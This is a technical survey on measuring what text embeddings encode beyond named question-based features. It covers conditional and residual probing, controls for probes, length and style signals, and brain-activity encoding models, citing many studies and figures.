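$$H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid R)=\inf_{f\in\mathcal V}\;\mathbb E\big[-\log_2 f[R](Y)\big]$$

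Here $f[R](Y)$ is the probability that the predictor gives to the correct label. For a property that is true of half the texts, the loss is 1 bit if the representation is no help and 0 if the predictor is always right and fully confident. With the answers $Q$ as the baseline and $E$ as the embedding, the gain is

$$I_{\mathcal V}(E\to Y\mid Q)=H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid Q)-H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid Q,E)$$

The restriction to a family of predictors matters because ordinary information theory ignores the effort of decoding. It counts an encrypted document as carrying as much information about its topic as the readable version. *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (2022) points out that usable information never exceeds ordinary information, so a positive result guarantees that the information is there. But a positive gain from adding the embedding to the answers does not guarantee that the embedding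 contains information the answers lack. If the embedding contains the product of two answers and the predictors are linear, adding it can improve the prediction of a property that the answers already determine.

Hewitt and colleagues used the language models ELMo and RoBERTa in their case study. The baseline was each model's input layer, which consists of static word embeddings, so the study did not condition on named features. Linear probes predicted five properties: coarse and fine part-of-speech tags, grammatical relations, named entities and sentiment.

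The older comparison suggested that part-of-speech information fades in RoBERTa's later layers. Conditional probing showed that the information that fades was already in the input layer, and that the information missing from that layer stays accessible much deeper in the network. In ELMo, conditioning reduced the first contextual layer's advantage over the second on coarse part-of-speech tags from 0.04 bits to 0.02. It also narrowed the differences between RoBERTa's layers for grammatical relations, but did not change the results for named entities or sentiment.

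*How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) shows that for numerical properties, with squared error as the loss, the gain is the increase in $R^2$, the share of variation explained. Garg also applied the test to Othello-GPT, a model trained on the moves of a board game in which players flip each other's discs. The baseline recorded who had placed each disc but not the flips. Adding the model's internal state changed the accuracy of linear probes by −0.001 when they classified each square as black, white or empty, but raised it from 0.81 to 0.99 when they classified each square as "mine", "theirs" or "empty". A nonlinear probe found some of the missing information about black and white, so a gain of zero may only mean that the property is stored in a form the family of probes cannot extract.

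*Geometric Probing for Algorithm Selection in Continuous Black-Box Optimization* (2026) uses the same test to measure what a learned representation of an optimisation problem adds to existing descriptions when predicting how well different solvers will do. Adding the representation consistently improved the predictions, but this did not always lead to a better choice of solver.

### When the two tests disagree

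If both probes are linear, the loss is squared error and there are plenty of texts, the tests agree exactly. Because the residual is uncorrelated with the answers, the variation that each explains simply adds up:

$$R^2_{Q,E}-R^2_{Q}=R^2_{\text{residual}}$$

Steier's results fit this well. For one network, the residual explained 51.3% of the variation in the gap, or 84% of what composition had left unexplained. A separate calculation that also removed composition from the gap gave 83%.

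Flexible probes behave differently. Suppose a question asks whether a film review uses positive words, the embedding also records whether the reviewer is sarcastic, and the four combinations of these two features are equally common.

| Wording | Tone | Did the reviewer like the film? |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | Sincere | Yes |
| Positive | Sarcastic | No |
| Negative | Sincere | No |
| Negative | Sarcastic | Yes |

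Whether the reviewer liked the film is the *exclusive-or* of the two columns: changing either one reverses the verdict. Subtracting the answer about wording leaves only tone. Half of the sincere reviews are favourable and so are half of the sarcastic ones, so no residual probe, however powerful, can beat guessing. The answer about wording is equally useless alone, which leaves 1 bit of uncertainty. But a flexible probe that receives both the answer and the embedding can work out every verdict, so the conditional gain is one full bit. (A linear conditional probe would gain nothing, because no weighted sum of wording and tone gives the verdict.)

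In the reverse case, a nonlinear residual probe recovers a combination of answers that anyone holding the answers could already have worked out.

Steier found something similar with average atomic mass, which can be calculated from the shares of the elements. A linear probe could not recover it from the residuals, but a flexible method that combines many decision trees explained 68% to 95% of its variation. Steier attributes this to nonlinear functions of composition in the embeddings, which regression does not remove. The subtraction may also have added some of the information, as it did in Hamdan and colleagues' bank data.

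Steier recommends using only linear probes on residuals, but they would miss the reviewer's verdict. It seems better to keep the flexible probe and give it the named features as well as the embedding. The trees could then compute atomic mass from composition alone, so it would not be counted as information from the embedding. This would also remove the subtraction step and any leakage it causes. The weak point of conditional probing is its baseline, the probe trained on the answers alone. If that probe is too simple or has too few texts to learn from, information it could have extracted from the answers will be attributed to the embedding.

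### Subtracting colours and shapes from scene embeddings

The most complete subtraction experiment of this kind, in *How can embedding models bind concepts?* (Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh, 2026), used CLIP embeddings of simple scenes. CLIP is a pair of encoders that place images and captions in a shared space. It recognises colours and shapes well, but when it matches images to captions it struggles to tell a red cube and a blue sphere from a blue cube and a red sphere. Uselis and colleagues asked whether a scene's embedding nevertheless records which colour belongs to which shape.

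Each scene had two objects, each labeled with the concepts that made it up, such as red and cube. The researchers estimated the component for "red" by averaging the embeddings of all scenes containing something red, and the component for "red cube" by averaging those of all scenes containing a red cube. They then subtracted either the concept components or the two object components from each scene's embedding, and trained new linear probes on what was left. A probe's prediction for a scene counted as correct only if it ranked everything present above everything absent.

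As a control, they repeated the subtraction after shuffling the list of components once, so that every scene with something red might lose the component for green instead. The table gives the share of scenes that the probes got right with CLIP.

| Subtracted | Captions: concepts | Captions: objects | Images: concepts | Images: objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
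| Concept components | 0.06 | 0.99 | 0.05 | 0.85 |
| Object components | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Permuted concept components | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Permuted object components | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.92 |

After the concepts were subtracted, the probes could still identify the objects in almost every caption and in most images. The subtraction can't have added information about which colour goes with which shape, because it removes the same four components from a scene with a red cube and a blue sphere as from one with a blue cube and a red sphere. Both scenes also give the same answers to questions such as "Is anything red?" and "Is there a cube?", so a list of such questions would miss the pairing even if every answer were accurate.

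Concept components accounted for about 83% of the variance in the caption embeddings, yet the small residual still held information of interest. A high fraction of variance explained therefore does not show that little of interest remains.

The low scores for concepts also need careful interpretation. Anyone who can tell that a scene contains a red cube knows that it contains something red, so colour was still in the residual, in a form that a linear colour probe could not use.

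The permuted components barely affected CLIP's concept scores for captions, which rules out the explanation that subtracting any vectors of that kind would have erased the concepts. But in an untrained caption encoder with random weights, subtracting permuted object components raised the object score from 0.60 to 0.93, probably because a single fixed shuffle still gives every kind of object its own vector. Subtracting the same wrong vector from every scene with a red cube marks those scenes, and a probe can learn the mark. A high object score after this control is therefore weak evidence about what the encoder had recorded.

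After the correct concepts were subtracted, the object score for captions was 0.99 for CLIP but only 0.26 for untrained encoders with random weights, so training made a large difference. For images, the scores were 0.85 and 0.66, so much of the pairing remains even in an untrained network.

These scenes are far simpler than ordinary documents. The captions follow a fixed template, and the removed features are labelled concepts that describe each scene completely and without error. A language model's answers to questions about real texts would be neither complete nor free of error.

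### Controls for a residual probe

A probe's score may change after a subtraction just because the embedding has lost dimensions. If a method deletes 29 directions, the researcher should also delete 29 random ones and compare the scores. Regression doesn't delete particular directions, so the researcher should instead shuffle the answers among the texts and fit the regression again. This removes any connection between the answers and the texts, which avoids the traces that a fixed shuffle of identities leaves.

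The researcher can also shuffle the probe's labels to see what score the procedure produces when there is nothing to find, which may not be chance level. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) examines published scores that came from the best of many layers in a language model. Directions derived from shuffled labels reached 70% to 116% of those scores when the best layer was chosen in the same way. Someone who tests many properties on a residual and reports the most successful one has the same problem.

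The number of shuffles limits how strong the evidence can be. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) uses 20 shuffles for each comparison and notes that the smallest possible p-value is therefore 1/21, or about 0.048. Testing 100 properties with the usual correction for multiple tests would require at least 1,999 shuffles for each property.

A probe on the named features alone shows how much was left to explain. Garg made a similar comparison for earlier research that had used probes on a chatbot's internal state to predict users' age, gender, education and social status. Those probes were 94% to 98% accurate, but a classifier that only counted words and short strings of letters in the conversations was 92% to 98% accurate. Language models told to have those attributes had played the users, and their wording revealed the attributes. The scores therefore don't establish whether the chatbot represents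 its users.

Garg argues that a gain should also be compared with a ceiling, the best prediction that the full input would allow. In one experiment, a change in the data lowered a model's conditional gain from 0.58 to 0.31, but it also lowered the maximum possible gain from 0.62 to 0.33. The model was still capturing about 95% of the possible gain, so the drop did not show that its representation had got worse. The same caution applies when comparing residuals across collections of texts.

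Finally, new texts are a weak test if they closely resemble the old ones. Garg found that a classifier using only the wording of statements such as "sixty-one is larger than fifty-two" could predict whether they were true with 97% to 99% accuracy on unseen statements of the same type. When the classifier had to judge Spanish–English translations instead, its accuracy fell to chance, while published probes of a language model's internal state reached 97%. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) therefore keeps entire types of scenario out of training. A test of a residual could hold out whole topics or sources in the same way.

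*Layer-Readout Interfaces in EEG Foundation Models* (2026) combines several of these precautions for models of brain recordings. It predicts a middle layer from the final layer, using a predictor fitted on different participants, and adds the residual to a probe on the final layer. It then repeats the test with the residuals shuffled among trials.

### Information that a model carries but does not use

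Even a well-controlled probe shows only that information is available. Search engines usually compare embeddings by cosine similarity, which gives little weight to small differences. Suppose embeddings have length 1 and one coordinate is +0.01 for sarcastic texts and −0.01 for sincere ones. A probe can detect sarcasm perfectly by putting a large weight on that coordinate, yet the coordinate shifts the similarity between two texts by only 0.0001.

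In other models too, a probe can read information that the model doesn't appear to use. *The Objective Decides* (2026) describes a network that predicts how a physical system will move. A linear probe could read the system's energy from the network's internal state almost perfectly. Yet changing the energy encoded in that state affected the next prediction no more than a matched change in a random direction.

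The mismatch can also run the other way. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports that, in image models that count objects, replacing some parts of the middle layers changed the model's count, although probes found little information about the count in those parts.

To test whether a model uses a piece of information, researchers have to change that information and see whether the output changes. Elazar and colleagues (2021) introduced amnesic probing, which removes a property from a model's internal state and measures how the model's behaviour changes. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) stresses that the removal must be complete and leave everything else intact. *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (Guerner, Liu and colleagues, 2023) analyses why this is difficult.

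In a hypothetical language, "walk" appears only in the plural and "go" only in the singular. Even if a researcher deletes exactly the direction that encodes number, the verb's identity still reveals it. A powerful probe would find all 0.88 bits of the original information, making it look as if the deletion had failed. To prevent the probe from recovering number, the researcher would have to delete the verb's identity too.

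Guerner and colleagues therefore break the correlation artificially. They split each internal vector into a concept part and a remainder, then combine the concept part from one context with the remainder from another. They evaluate the result using the language model's own next-word probabilities instead of a trained probe. This tests whether the remainder still carries information the model uses to choose grammatical number, and whether removing the concept part has damaged anything else.

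In both GPT-2 and Llama 2, removing the concept part that LEACE found for English verb number erased about three quarters of the information about number and left other information almost intact. Setting the concept part to singular or plural also made the models prefer the matching verb form nearly as reliably as they had originally chosen the correct one. The same intervention failed for grammatical gender in a French model, which the researchers attribute to that model's smaller size and more limited training.

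The method could help distinguish a poor subtraction from a correlation between topics in a question-based residual. If a probe still detects "about mathematics", the cause may be leftover mathematical content or a style that mathematicians share. An embedding model doesn't predict the next word, so a researcher would need to judge by another output, such as the order of search results.

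## Length, punctuation and style in embeddings

If mathematicians share a style, part of it will show up in things a program can count, such as sentence length or the number of symbols. These surface statistics are a good first test of a residual because they need no labeling and can be counted with almost no errors. But most published measurements are of raw embeddings, so they show only what a residual could contain.

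### Correlating a residual with surface statistics

The researcher first computes the statistics for every text, including the number of words, the average sentence length, punctuation marks per 100 words, and the share of function words like "the" and "of". Word counts work better as logarithms, since the difference between 10 and 20 words matters more than the difference between 1,010 and 1,020. The counts should cover only the text the encoder received. For example, in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, Liu and Shu (2026) gave one of their encoders at most 256 tokens of each comment, so its embedding could not reflect how far a comment ran past that limit.

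Next, a linear model learns to predict one statistic $s$ from the residual, using some of the texts. Its predictions $\hat s_i$ for the other texts give a held-out score:

$$R^2 = 1-\frac{\sum_i (s_i-\hat s_i)^2}{\sum_i (s_i-\bar s)^2}$$

Here $\bar s$ is the average of the statistic. A score of 1 means perfect prediction, and a score of 0 or less means the model did no better than guessing the average. The model should use the whole residual, because testing one coordinate at a time can miss a statistic that is spread across many coordinates. If 100 uncorrelated coordinates each have a correlation of 0.1 with length, each explains only 1% of the variation in length, but together they explain all of it.

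As with a residual probe, shuffling the statistics among the texts and repeating the fit shows what scores chance would produce. To correct for testing many statistics, the researcher can keep each text's statistics together when shuffling and record only the highest score from each shuffle. A real score counts as significant if it beats at least 95% of these highest scores. This also accounts for correlations between statistics, such as word count and sentence count.

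With enough texts, even a tiny correlation will be statistically significant, so the size of $R^2$ matters more than the p-value. The scores for the original embedding and for the answers alone are again useful for comparison.

A correlation also does not prove that the embedding encodes the statistic itself. Angry texts may contain more exclamation marks, and the embedding may encode the anger instead. To separate the two, a researcher can remove the exclamation marks, embed the texts again and check whether the embeddings move along the direction that predicted exclamation marks.

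Rescaling every residual to the same length, as cosine similarity does, can create false results. Liu and Shu found an example in an experiment on short stories. Stories by writers who had seen an idea from an AI model resembled one another more than other writers' stories did, and the raw embeddings from all three encoders showed this. When Liu and Shu subtracted the average embedding and rescaled the remainder, the effect reversed for all three. The AI-assisted stories were closer to the average, so subtracting it left short vectors, and rescaling magnified the noise in them. Texts that the questions describe well will also have short residuals, so rescaling can magnify their noise too.

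### Length in raw embeddings

SONAR is an autoencoder for text, in which one network turns a sentence into a vector and another rebuilds the sentence from it. *SPARTA* (Zinkovich, Antonov and colleagues, 2025) used SONAR to write paraphrases that mislead image models, and also examined SONAR's embeddings of 790 short requests to pick out something in a picture. One dimension, number 654, had a correlation of −0.956 with the number of tokens, so a linear fit on that dimension explains 91% of the variation in length. For 100 randomly chosen dimensions, the average absolute correlation was 0.20.

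Zinkovich and colleagues concluded that SONAR stores length in its own coordinate. The comparison figure suggests that many other dimensions also carry length or something that goes with it, since the average would be about 0.03 for 790 texts with no real relationship. Longer requests may also differ in grammar, because some requests in this collection are fragments and others are full sentences.

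Foland (2025), in *An Automated Length-Aware Quality Metric for Summarization*, reached the opposite conclusion about another encoder, MiniLM. Foland wanted to score summaries by how much meaning they keep for their length, and the scores would be wrong if the embeddings recorded length directly. A language model wrote eight paraphrases of each of 490 paragraphs, some concise and some wordy. No dimension had a correlation above 0.45 with a paraphrase's length relative to the original, and neither the dimensions nor the principal components (the directions in which the embeddings vary most) showed a strong pattern.

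This is good evidence that MiniLM has no equivalent of SONAR's dimension 654, but it isn't evidence that length is absent. The correlations had a standard deviation of about 0.2, whereas chance would give less than 0.05 even if only the 490 original paragraphs counted as independent. Foland tested the directions one at a time and never tried to predict length from the whole vector.

Liu and Shu took 20,000 Reddit comments of at least 150 words, cut each to its first 10, 20, 40, 80 and 150 words, and measured the average cosine similarity between different comments at each length. With DeBERTa, a language model not trained to compare sentences, the average rose from 0.904 at 10 words to 0.968 at 150. With BGE, which is trained for similarity, it rose from 0.452 to 0.612. With mpnet, another similarity encoder, it stayed between 0.125 and 0.151 with no steady trend.

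Differences of this size can mislead researchers. Liu had earlier found that comments by conservatives in one forum grew more alike after late 2022, while comments by liberals in another changed much less. The conservatives' comments had shrunk from an average of 109 words in 2019 to 61 in 2022 and then levelled off. Liu and Shu replaced every comment with a random one of similar length, from any group or month, and the replacements reproduced 81% of the difference between the two groups. A researcher who finds that a residual tracks political views or dates could run the same check.

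### Why the encoders disagree

Part of the explanation is pooling, the step that combines many token vectors into one. Imagine that each token's vector is a part $m$ common to all tokens plus an independent random part with variance $\sigma^2$. Averaging $k$ tokens keeps $m$ and shrinks the variance of the random part to $\sigma^2/k$, so the similarity between two unrelated texts is roughly

$$\frac{\lVert m\rVert^2}{\lVert m\rVert^2+\sigma^2/k}$$

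If $\lVert m\rVert^2$ is a tenth of $\sigma^2$, the similarity is 0.5 at 10 tokens and 0.94 at 150. If there is no common part, the similarity stays at zero at any length. This model fits the ranking of the encoders. On Reddit, random pairs of comments had an average similarity of 0.924 with DeBERTa, 0.520 with BGE and 0.111 with mpnet, so mpnet has the smallest common part. Training for similarity tends to shrink this part by pushing unrelated texts apart, though BGE evidently kept much of it.

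Real tokens are not independent, and Gao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Pooling and Semantic Shift*, argue that the variety of a text's content matters more than its length. They consider a text of $k$ sentences whose vectors all have length 1. Let $D$ be the average cosine distance (1 minus the cosine) between pairs of sentences. The average distance between the pooled vector and the sentences is then exactly

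$$C = 1-\sqrt{1-\frac{k-1}{k}D}$$

For ten sentences on much the same subject, with $D=0.1$, $C$ is about 0.05. For ten varied sentences, with $D=0.6$, it is 0.32, and for a hundred such sentences it rises only to 0.36. The formula assumes plain averaging, but Gao and colleagues found a similar pattern when they joined ten sentences from a corpus of arXiv papers and embedded the result as one text with an encoder. The more the sentences differed, the further the text's embedding lay from their individual embeddings, with a rank correlation of 0.88.

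The truncation experiment changes a comment's content as well as its length, because the first 150 words usually cover more points than the first 10. Some of what looks like length in an embedding may therefore be breadth of content, which could be measured with questions.

The training objective probably matters too. SONAR's second network has to rebuild the sentence, so information about its length is useful. Training an encoder to place paraphrases close together favors ignoring length, and Foland's test used paraphrases. The results also depend on the collection of texts. When Liu and Shu repeated the truncation on answers from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, BGE's similarity hardly changed with length, while mpnet's fell with length up to about 40 words.

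Finally, the three studies measured different things. Average similarity depends mainly on the direction that all embeddings share, so an encoder can record length in other directions without changing the average much. Liu and Shu found mpnet's length signal mostly in its 6th to 20th strongest directions, so mpnet's residual could still predict length well despite its flat curve on Reddit.

Subtracting the average embedding, the first step in computing a residual, removes the shared direction but not the effect of length. After Liu and Shu subtracted the average from the DeBERTa embeddings and rescaled them, the similarity was 0.337 at 10 words, 0.026 at 40 and 0.321 at 150. Very short and very long comments each occupied a region of their own, away from the average.

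### Removing length instead of meaning

Conversely, Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, removed length from a language model's internal vectors and tested whether a property of the content remained. The model read workplace conversations in which several sources gave conflicting estimates. One source defended its figure with either a suitable method or technical jargon that did not fit the task. Pradhan and Goley trained a linear probe to tell the two apart in one field, such as venture capital, and tested it in another, such as public health. The average AUROC for OLMo 3.1 was 0.92.

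The jargon messages were also shorter, and length alone distinguished the two kinds with an AUROC of 0.81. Pradhan and Goley therefore used a regression to find the direction that best predicted length, deleted it and trained the probe again. The probe's average AUROC fell to 0.79, still far above the 0.5 expected from guessing, so it had probably been using more than length.

The drop of 0.13 does not measure how much length had contributed. Length did not help distinguish the two kinds of message in the venture capital conversations, so a probe trained on them probably made little use of it. Yet that probe's score on marketing conversations fell from 0.98 to 0.80 after the deletion, which apparently removed useful information along with length. The score of the probe trained on marketing and tested on venture capital rose from 0.84 to 0.91, apparently because the deletion removed a misleading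 cue.

The 0.79 may also still partly reflect length, because deleting the direction that best predicts a property is equivalent to one round of INLP, which can leave some correlation with that property.

Pradhan and Goley repeated the test with the density of technical terms. OLMo's average fell only to 0.89, and the average for a second model, Qwen, rose from 0.83 to 0.93. They note that removing one statistic does not remove related ones, such as the number of sentences or the density of punctuation.

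When a probe suggests that a residual still records whether a text is about mathematics, the researcher can use the same design to check whether this holds among texts of similar length. Liu and Shu found that comparing texts within five bands of length was more reliable than deleting directions. With DeBERTa, comparing within bands reduced the apparent political difference from 3.96 standard deviations to 1.09, which was no longer statistically significant. Deleting the strongest direction instead gave estimates from 15.1 to −2.3, depending on the starting year.

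### Style and topic

Style is harder to isolate than length because people write differently about different subjects. *Embedding Style Beyond Topics* (Icard, Zve and colleagues, 2025) used two French books to vary style and topic separately. Raymond Queneau's *Exercices de style* retells one episode on a bus in many styles, while Félix Fénéon's *Nouvelles en trois lignes* reports many different events in a single terse style. GPT-4o rewrote Queneau's versions in Fénéon's style and Fénéon's reports in Queneau's many styles. The originals and rewrites formed four groups of 73 texts, in both French and English, one for each combination of fixed or varied topic and fixed or varied style.

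Icard and colleagues then compressed the embeddings from 12 models to two dimensions and measured how widely each group spread out. Varying the topic spread the embeddings more than varying the style did in nine of the models in French and 11 in English. The effect of style was less consistent. Varying it increased the spread in every model among texts on many topics, but significantly reduced the spread in six of the 12 among the English versions of the bus story.

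The English results may partly reflect text length. The instructions for rewriting the bus story in Fénéon's style required fewer than 30 words, so the texts that shared a style were also uniformly short.

Icard and colleagues also correlated differences in spread with differences in countable features across the versions of the bus story. In French, the correlation was 0.36 for indexes of vocabulary complexity and readability, −0.28 for function words and −0.12 for punctuation. In English, the figures were 0.18, −0.25 and −0.10. The strongest correlation explains only 13% of the variation. But spread is a crude measure, because embeddings could record punctuation precisely without spreading out much as a result.

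Probes test this more directly. *STEB* (Rivera Soto, Wegmann and Aggazzotti, 2026), a benchmark of 96 datasets for testing how well embeddings capture style, includes linear classifiers that predict linguistic features from an embedding. For this part, Rivera Soto and colleagues left out features that might depend on meaning, such as the number of names, and divided each of the others into five equally common levels, so guessing would be right 20% of the time.

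Another part tests whether style can outweigh topic. The embedding has to match texts by style when one candidate has the same topic but a different style. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on both tests.

| Representation | Linguistic features | Matching style despite topic |
|---|---|---|
| mpnet (trained for meaning) | 46 | 15 |
| E5-large (trained for meaning) | 49 | 16 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B (trained for meaning) | 43 | 23 |
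| StyleDistance (trained for style) | 58 | 44 |
| RoBERTa-large (general language model) | 58 | 21 |
| Weighted counts of short sequences | 56 | 14 |

Embeddings trained for meaning contain a good deal of information about style, although counts of short sequences of characters, words and parts of speech contain more. Style has little effect on the embeddings' similarity scores, which usually follow topic when the two conflict. Style is therefore a plausible part of a residual even when an encoder's search results show little sign of it. However, the texts keep their natural lengths, so some of the classifiers may have succeeded partly by detecting length.

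Sun, Huang and colleagues (2026), two of whom had earlier helped develop the question-based method CQG-MBQA, argue in *Position* that embeddings capture surface meaning at the expense of implicit meaning. They use "surface meaning" to refer to literal content and topic, so their argument doesn't cover length or punctuation. They tested embeddings on seven datasets covering what a speaker implies, the speaker's stance, and social meaning such as veiled hate speech. A baseline that only records which tokens occur averaged 62.2% accuracy. Eight fairly small encoders averaged 64.8% to 69.8%, and the best embedding built on a large language model reached 75.2%.

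Sun and Huang's team call the improvement marginal, which is fair for the small encoders but less so for the large ones. One large model scored 71.5% at judging the political leaning of news articles, compared with 41.6% for the baseline. Such implicit meaning could also end up in a residual, where it would be easy to mistake for style. Sarcasm and hostility, for instance, may well affect both punctuation and word choice.

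### Asking about surface statistics

Yes/no questions can capture a text's form as well as its meaning, so form need not be left to the residual. Examples include "Is the text longer than 100 words?", "Does it contain an exclamation mark?" and "Is it formal?" QA-Emb's shortened list already includes a question about whether a sentence is grammatically complex.

A question set can account for length without asking about it. A long text usually mentions more things than a short one, so it tends to get more yes answers across thousands of questions about topics. A regression on the answers can in effect count the yeses, so subtracting its predictions from the embedding would remove part of any information about length.

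If length still shows up in the residual, there may have been no question about length, the language model may have answered it badly, or a yes-or-no answer may have been too coarse. A program can count words exactly, so a researcher can separate these causes by adding features one at a time and recomputing the residual after each one.

| Added to the removed features | If the residual then predicts length less well |
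|---|---|
| The language model's answers to "Is the text longer than 100 words?" | The question was missing |
| The correct answers to that question, from a program | The model had answered it badly |
| The logarithm of the exact word count | A yes or no was too coarse |

Coarse questions about length can leave much of its effect in an embedding, even when they are answered perfectly. Suppose the logarithm of length follows a bell curve and an embedding shifts in proportion to it. A question that divides the texts into a longer and a shorter half then removes $2/\pi$, or about 64%, of the variance due to length. If only one text in ten passes the threshold, the question removes 34%. Three questions that divide the texts into four equal groups remove 86%. Random errors at the illustrative rate of 11.5% used earlier for QA-Emb would reduce the figure for the even split from 64% to 38%, though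 the drop would be smaller if the errors mostly affected texts close to the threshold.

There is some evidence that language models answer questions about punctuation badly. Zinkovich and colleagues had models judge whether one request was a valid paraphrase of another, and counted any change in capitalisation or final punctuation as disqualifying. The models often missed these changes, so the researchers checked for them with a simple pattern-matching program. This evidence is limited because the models were judging paraphrases in general. A model, especially a current one, might do much better if asked directly whether a sentence ends with a full stop.

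Unlike length and punctuation, formality has no correct answer that a program can supply. Researchers would need people to rate a sample of texts, preferably on a graded scale rather than with a yes or no. Even then, a list of named attributes may not cover everything about style that an embedding records. STEB includes LISA, a 2023 style embedding whose dimensions stand for attributes described in words. Classifiers using LISA identified the linguistic features 46% of the time, while those using the opaque style embeddings did so 46% to 58% of the time.

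That gap could come from missing attributes or from poor judgements by the older language model that supplied LISA's training labels. A newer model also had trouble with style. In a small test by Rivera Soto and colleagues, GPT-5.2 had to find other texts by the same author, and it ranked a correct one first 59% of the time, compared with 83% for a style embedding.

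## Predicting brain activity with and without the named features

Probes and surface statistics can detect only the properties that a researcher thought to test. With brain recordings from people reading or listening, researchers can test an embedding's residual without naming a property in advance. If the residual helps predict those recordings, it carries something that varies with people's response to the text, even if nobody can yet describe it.

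### How an encoding model works

An *encoding model* is a regression that predicts recorded brain activity from features of the stimulus. Most of the studies in this section used fMRI, in which a scanner takes an image every second or two and measures blood oxygen in tens of thousands of small pieces of brain tissue, called voxels. The researcher converts the words around each image into a vector $x(t)$, which can be an embedding or a list of answers, and predicts the activity of voxel $v$ as a weighted sum:

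$$\hat y_v(t)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\theta_{v,k}^\top\,x(t-k)$$

The sum includes several earlier images because blood flow peaks about six seconds after a word. Ridge regression fits the weights $\theta$. The usual score is the correlation between predicted and actual activity during stories left out of the fit.

An encoding model is therefore a linear probe that predicts a voxel's activity instead of a property of the text. The rule for linear probes holds at least roughly here too, so with enough data, the residual explains about as much variance as the embedding explains beyond what the answers explain.

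In Benara and colleagues' tests of QA-Emb, the average correlation was only 0.116, and a voxel with that score has about 1.3% of its variance explained. Much of the rest is noise, and many voxels barely respond to language. Because the scores are so low, a tiny difference between representations can look large when expressed as a percentage.

### Questions against whole embeddings

Benara and colleagues used brain recordings of three people who each listened to more than 20 hours of podcast stories. QA-Emb's answers to 674 questions predicted the recordings 5% better than BERT's embeddings did and 7% worse than the best embeddings from the LLaMA family of language models. In one participant, just 29 questions scored higher (0.122) than Eng1000 (0.118), an older readable representation with 985 features based on which words occur together.

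A good brain score is weak evidence that a model's answers are accurate enough to subtract. When the small model that copies QA-Emb's answers replaced the original, the average brain score fell only from 0.114 to 0.111, although the two disagreed on more than a tenth of the answers. Each prediction draws on many questions and many ten-word windows, so individual errors largely cancel out. In a subtraction, the same errors would leave much of a question's effect in the residual.

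Singh, Antonello and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating scientific theories as predictive models in language neuroscience*, reported that answers to 35 questions predicted brain activity 12.0% better on average than LLaMA embeddings. They had chosen the 35 from 606 questions as the most useful for predicting the brain activity of three people, then tested them on new recordings from those three and from five others. When they fitted the models to only five stories, about 75 minutes of listening, the advantage grew to 43%.

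The questions did less well on electrocorticography (ECoG), which records from electrodes placed directly on the brain and tracks its activity much more closely in time. The recordings came from nine people listening to a 30-minute podcast. Singh and colleagues asked the 35 questions about each word, the last 1.5 seconds and the last 3 seconds, which gave 105 features. They then added measurements of the sound. The combined model roughly matched embeddings from GPT-2 XL, an older language model, at many of the time lags they tested.

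Nastase (2026), in *Open reviews*, generally accepts the results but asks whether they show that the questions are better than the embeddings. The average hides differences among the three main participants. LLaMA clearly did better in one, and the questions did better in the other two. In one of those two, the questions' lead disappeared when the analysis covered all voxels instead of a summary.

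Like Benara and colleagues, the team compressed each person's roughly 100,000 voxels into 100 components, fitted the models to those, and then converted the predictions back to voxels. Nastase suspects that this compression favours a small set of features, because it removes some of the variation that a large embedding could have predicted.

The embeddings were also at a disadvantage because Singh and colleagues gave LLaMA only ten words of context at a time, to match the windows used for the questions. Nastase doubts that longer windows would help much, but does not consider the comparison fair. QA-Emb's comparison had the same limit.

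The 35-question model's advantage with little data may have another explanation. Singh and colleagues chose the questions using all the training stories, so the "75-minute" model benefited from about 20 hours of recordings. The correlations behind the 43% also appear to be only about 0.015 and 0.025. Nastase suggests using a similar selection procedure to reduce the embedding to 35 numbers. If that version did equally well, the advantage would come from having few features rather than readable ones.

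Without the sound measurements, the questions were among the weakest models for predicting the electrode recordings. Nastase concludes that the sound features accounted for much of the combined model's performance, but would accept the more modest claim that the questions predict fMRI responses about as well as embeddings do and are easier to interpret.

For anyone interested in the residual, the most important criticism is that Singh and colleagues never fitted the questions and the embeddings together.

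### Why equal scores do not mean an empty residual

Suppose that the answers explain 6% of a voxel's variance and the embedding also explains 6%. They may be explaining the same 6% or two entirely different parts. *Variance partitioning* settles this by fitting a third model to both at once:

$$\text{only from the embedding}=R^2_{Q,E}-R^2_Q,\qquad \text{shared}=R^2_Q+R^2_E-R^2_{Q,E}$$

The table shows three possible results for the joint model.

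| Explained by both together | Shared | Only from the answers | Only from the embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| 8% | 4% | 2% | 2% |
| 12% | 0% | 6% | 6% |

The answers and the embedding predict equally well in every row, but the residual improves the prediction in every row except the first. The embedding can add something even when the answers predict better on their own. If the answers explained 7%, the embedding 6% and the joint model 9%, the embedding would still add 2 percentage points to what the answers explain.

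The 35 answers can beat an embedding of thousands of numbers, even though the embedding probably contains most of those answers. The regression has to estimate a weight for every number from limited, noisy data, so a short list of relevant features is easier to fit. This could explain why the questions' lead grew as the recordings got shorter.

A joint model with a single ridge penalty can give too little weight to a few dozen answers when it also includes thousands of embedding dimensions. Part of what the answers explain then appears to come only from the embedding. Nastase recommends banded ridge regression, which gives each set of features its own penalty.

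Kolling and Toneva made such a partition and found that 29% of what LLaMA2-7B's vectors explained was explained by those vectors alone. No comparable figure is available for QA-Emb or the 35 questions.

### Removing the individual words

The other approach is to subtract the named features from the embedding and fit the encoding model to what remains. In *Combining computational controls with natural text reveals new aspects of meaning composition*, Toneva, Mitchell and Wehbe (2022) used this approach to look for meaning that arises only when words combine. For example, a reader of "Mary finished the apple" understands that Mary ate it, although the word "eating" does not appear.

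Their embeddings came from ELMo, a language model that updates an internal state as it reads each word. They subtracted from that state whatever a ridge regression could predict from the static vectors of the 25 most recent words. The removed features were also opaque, but they clearly represent each word taken by itself.

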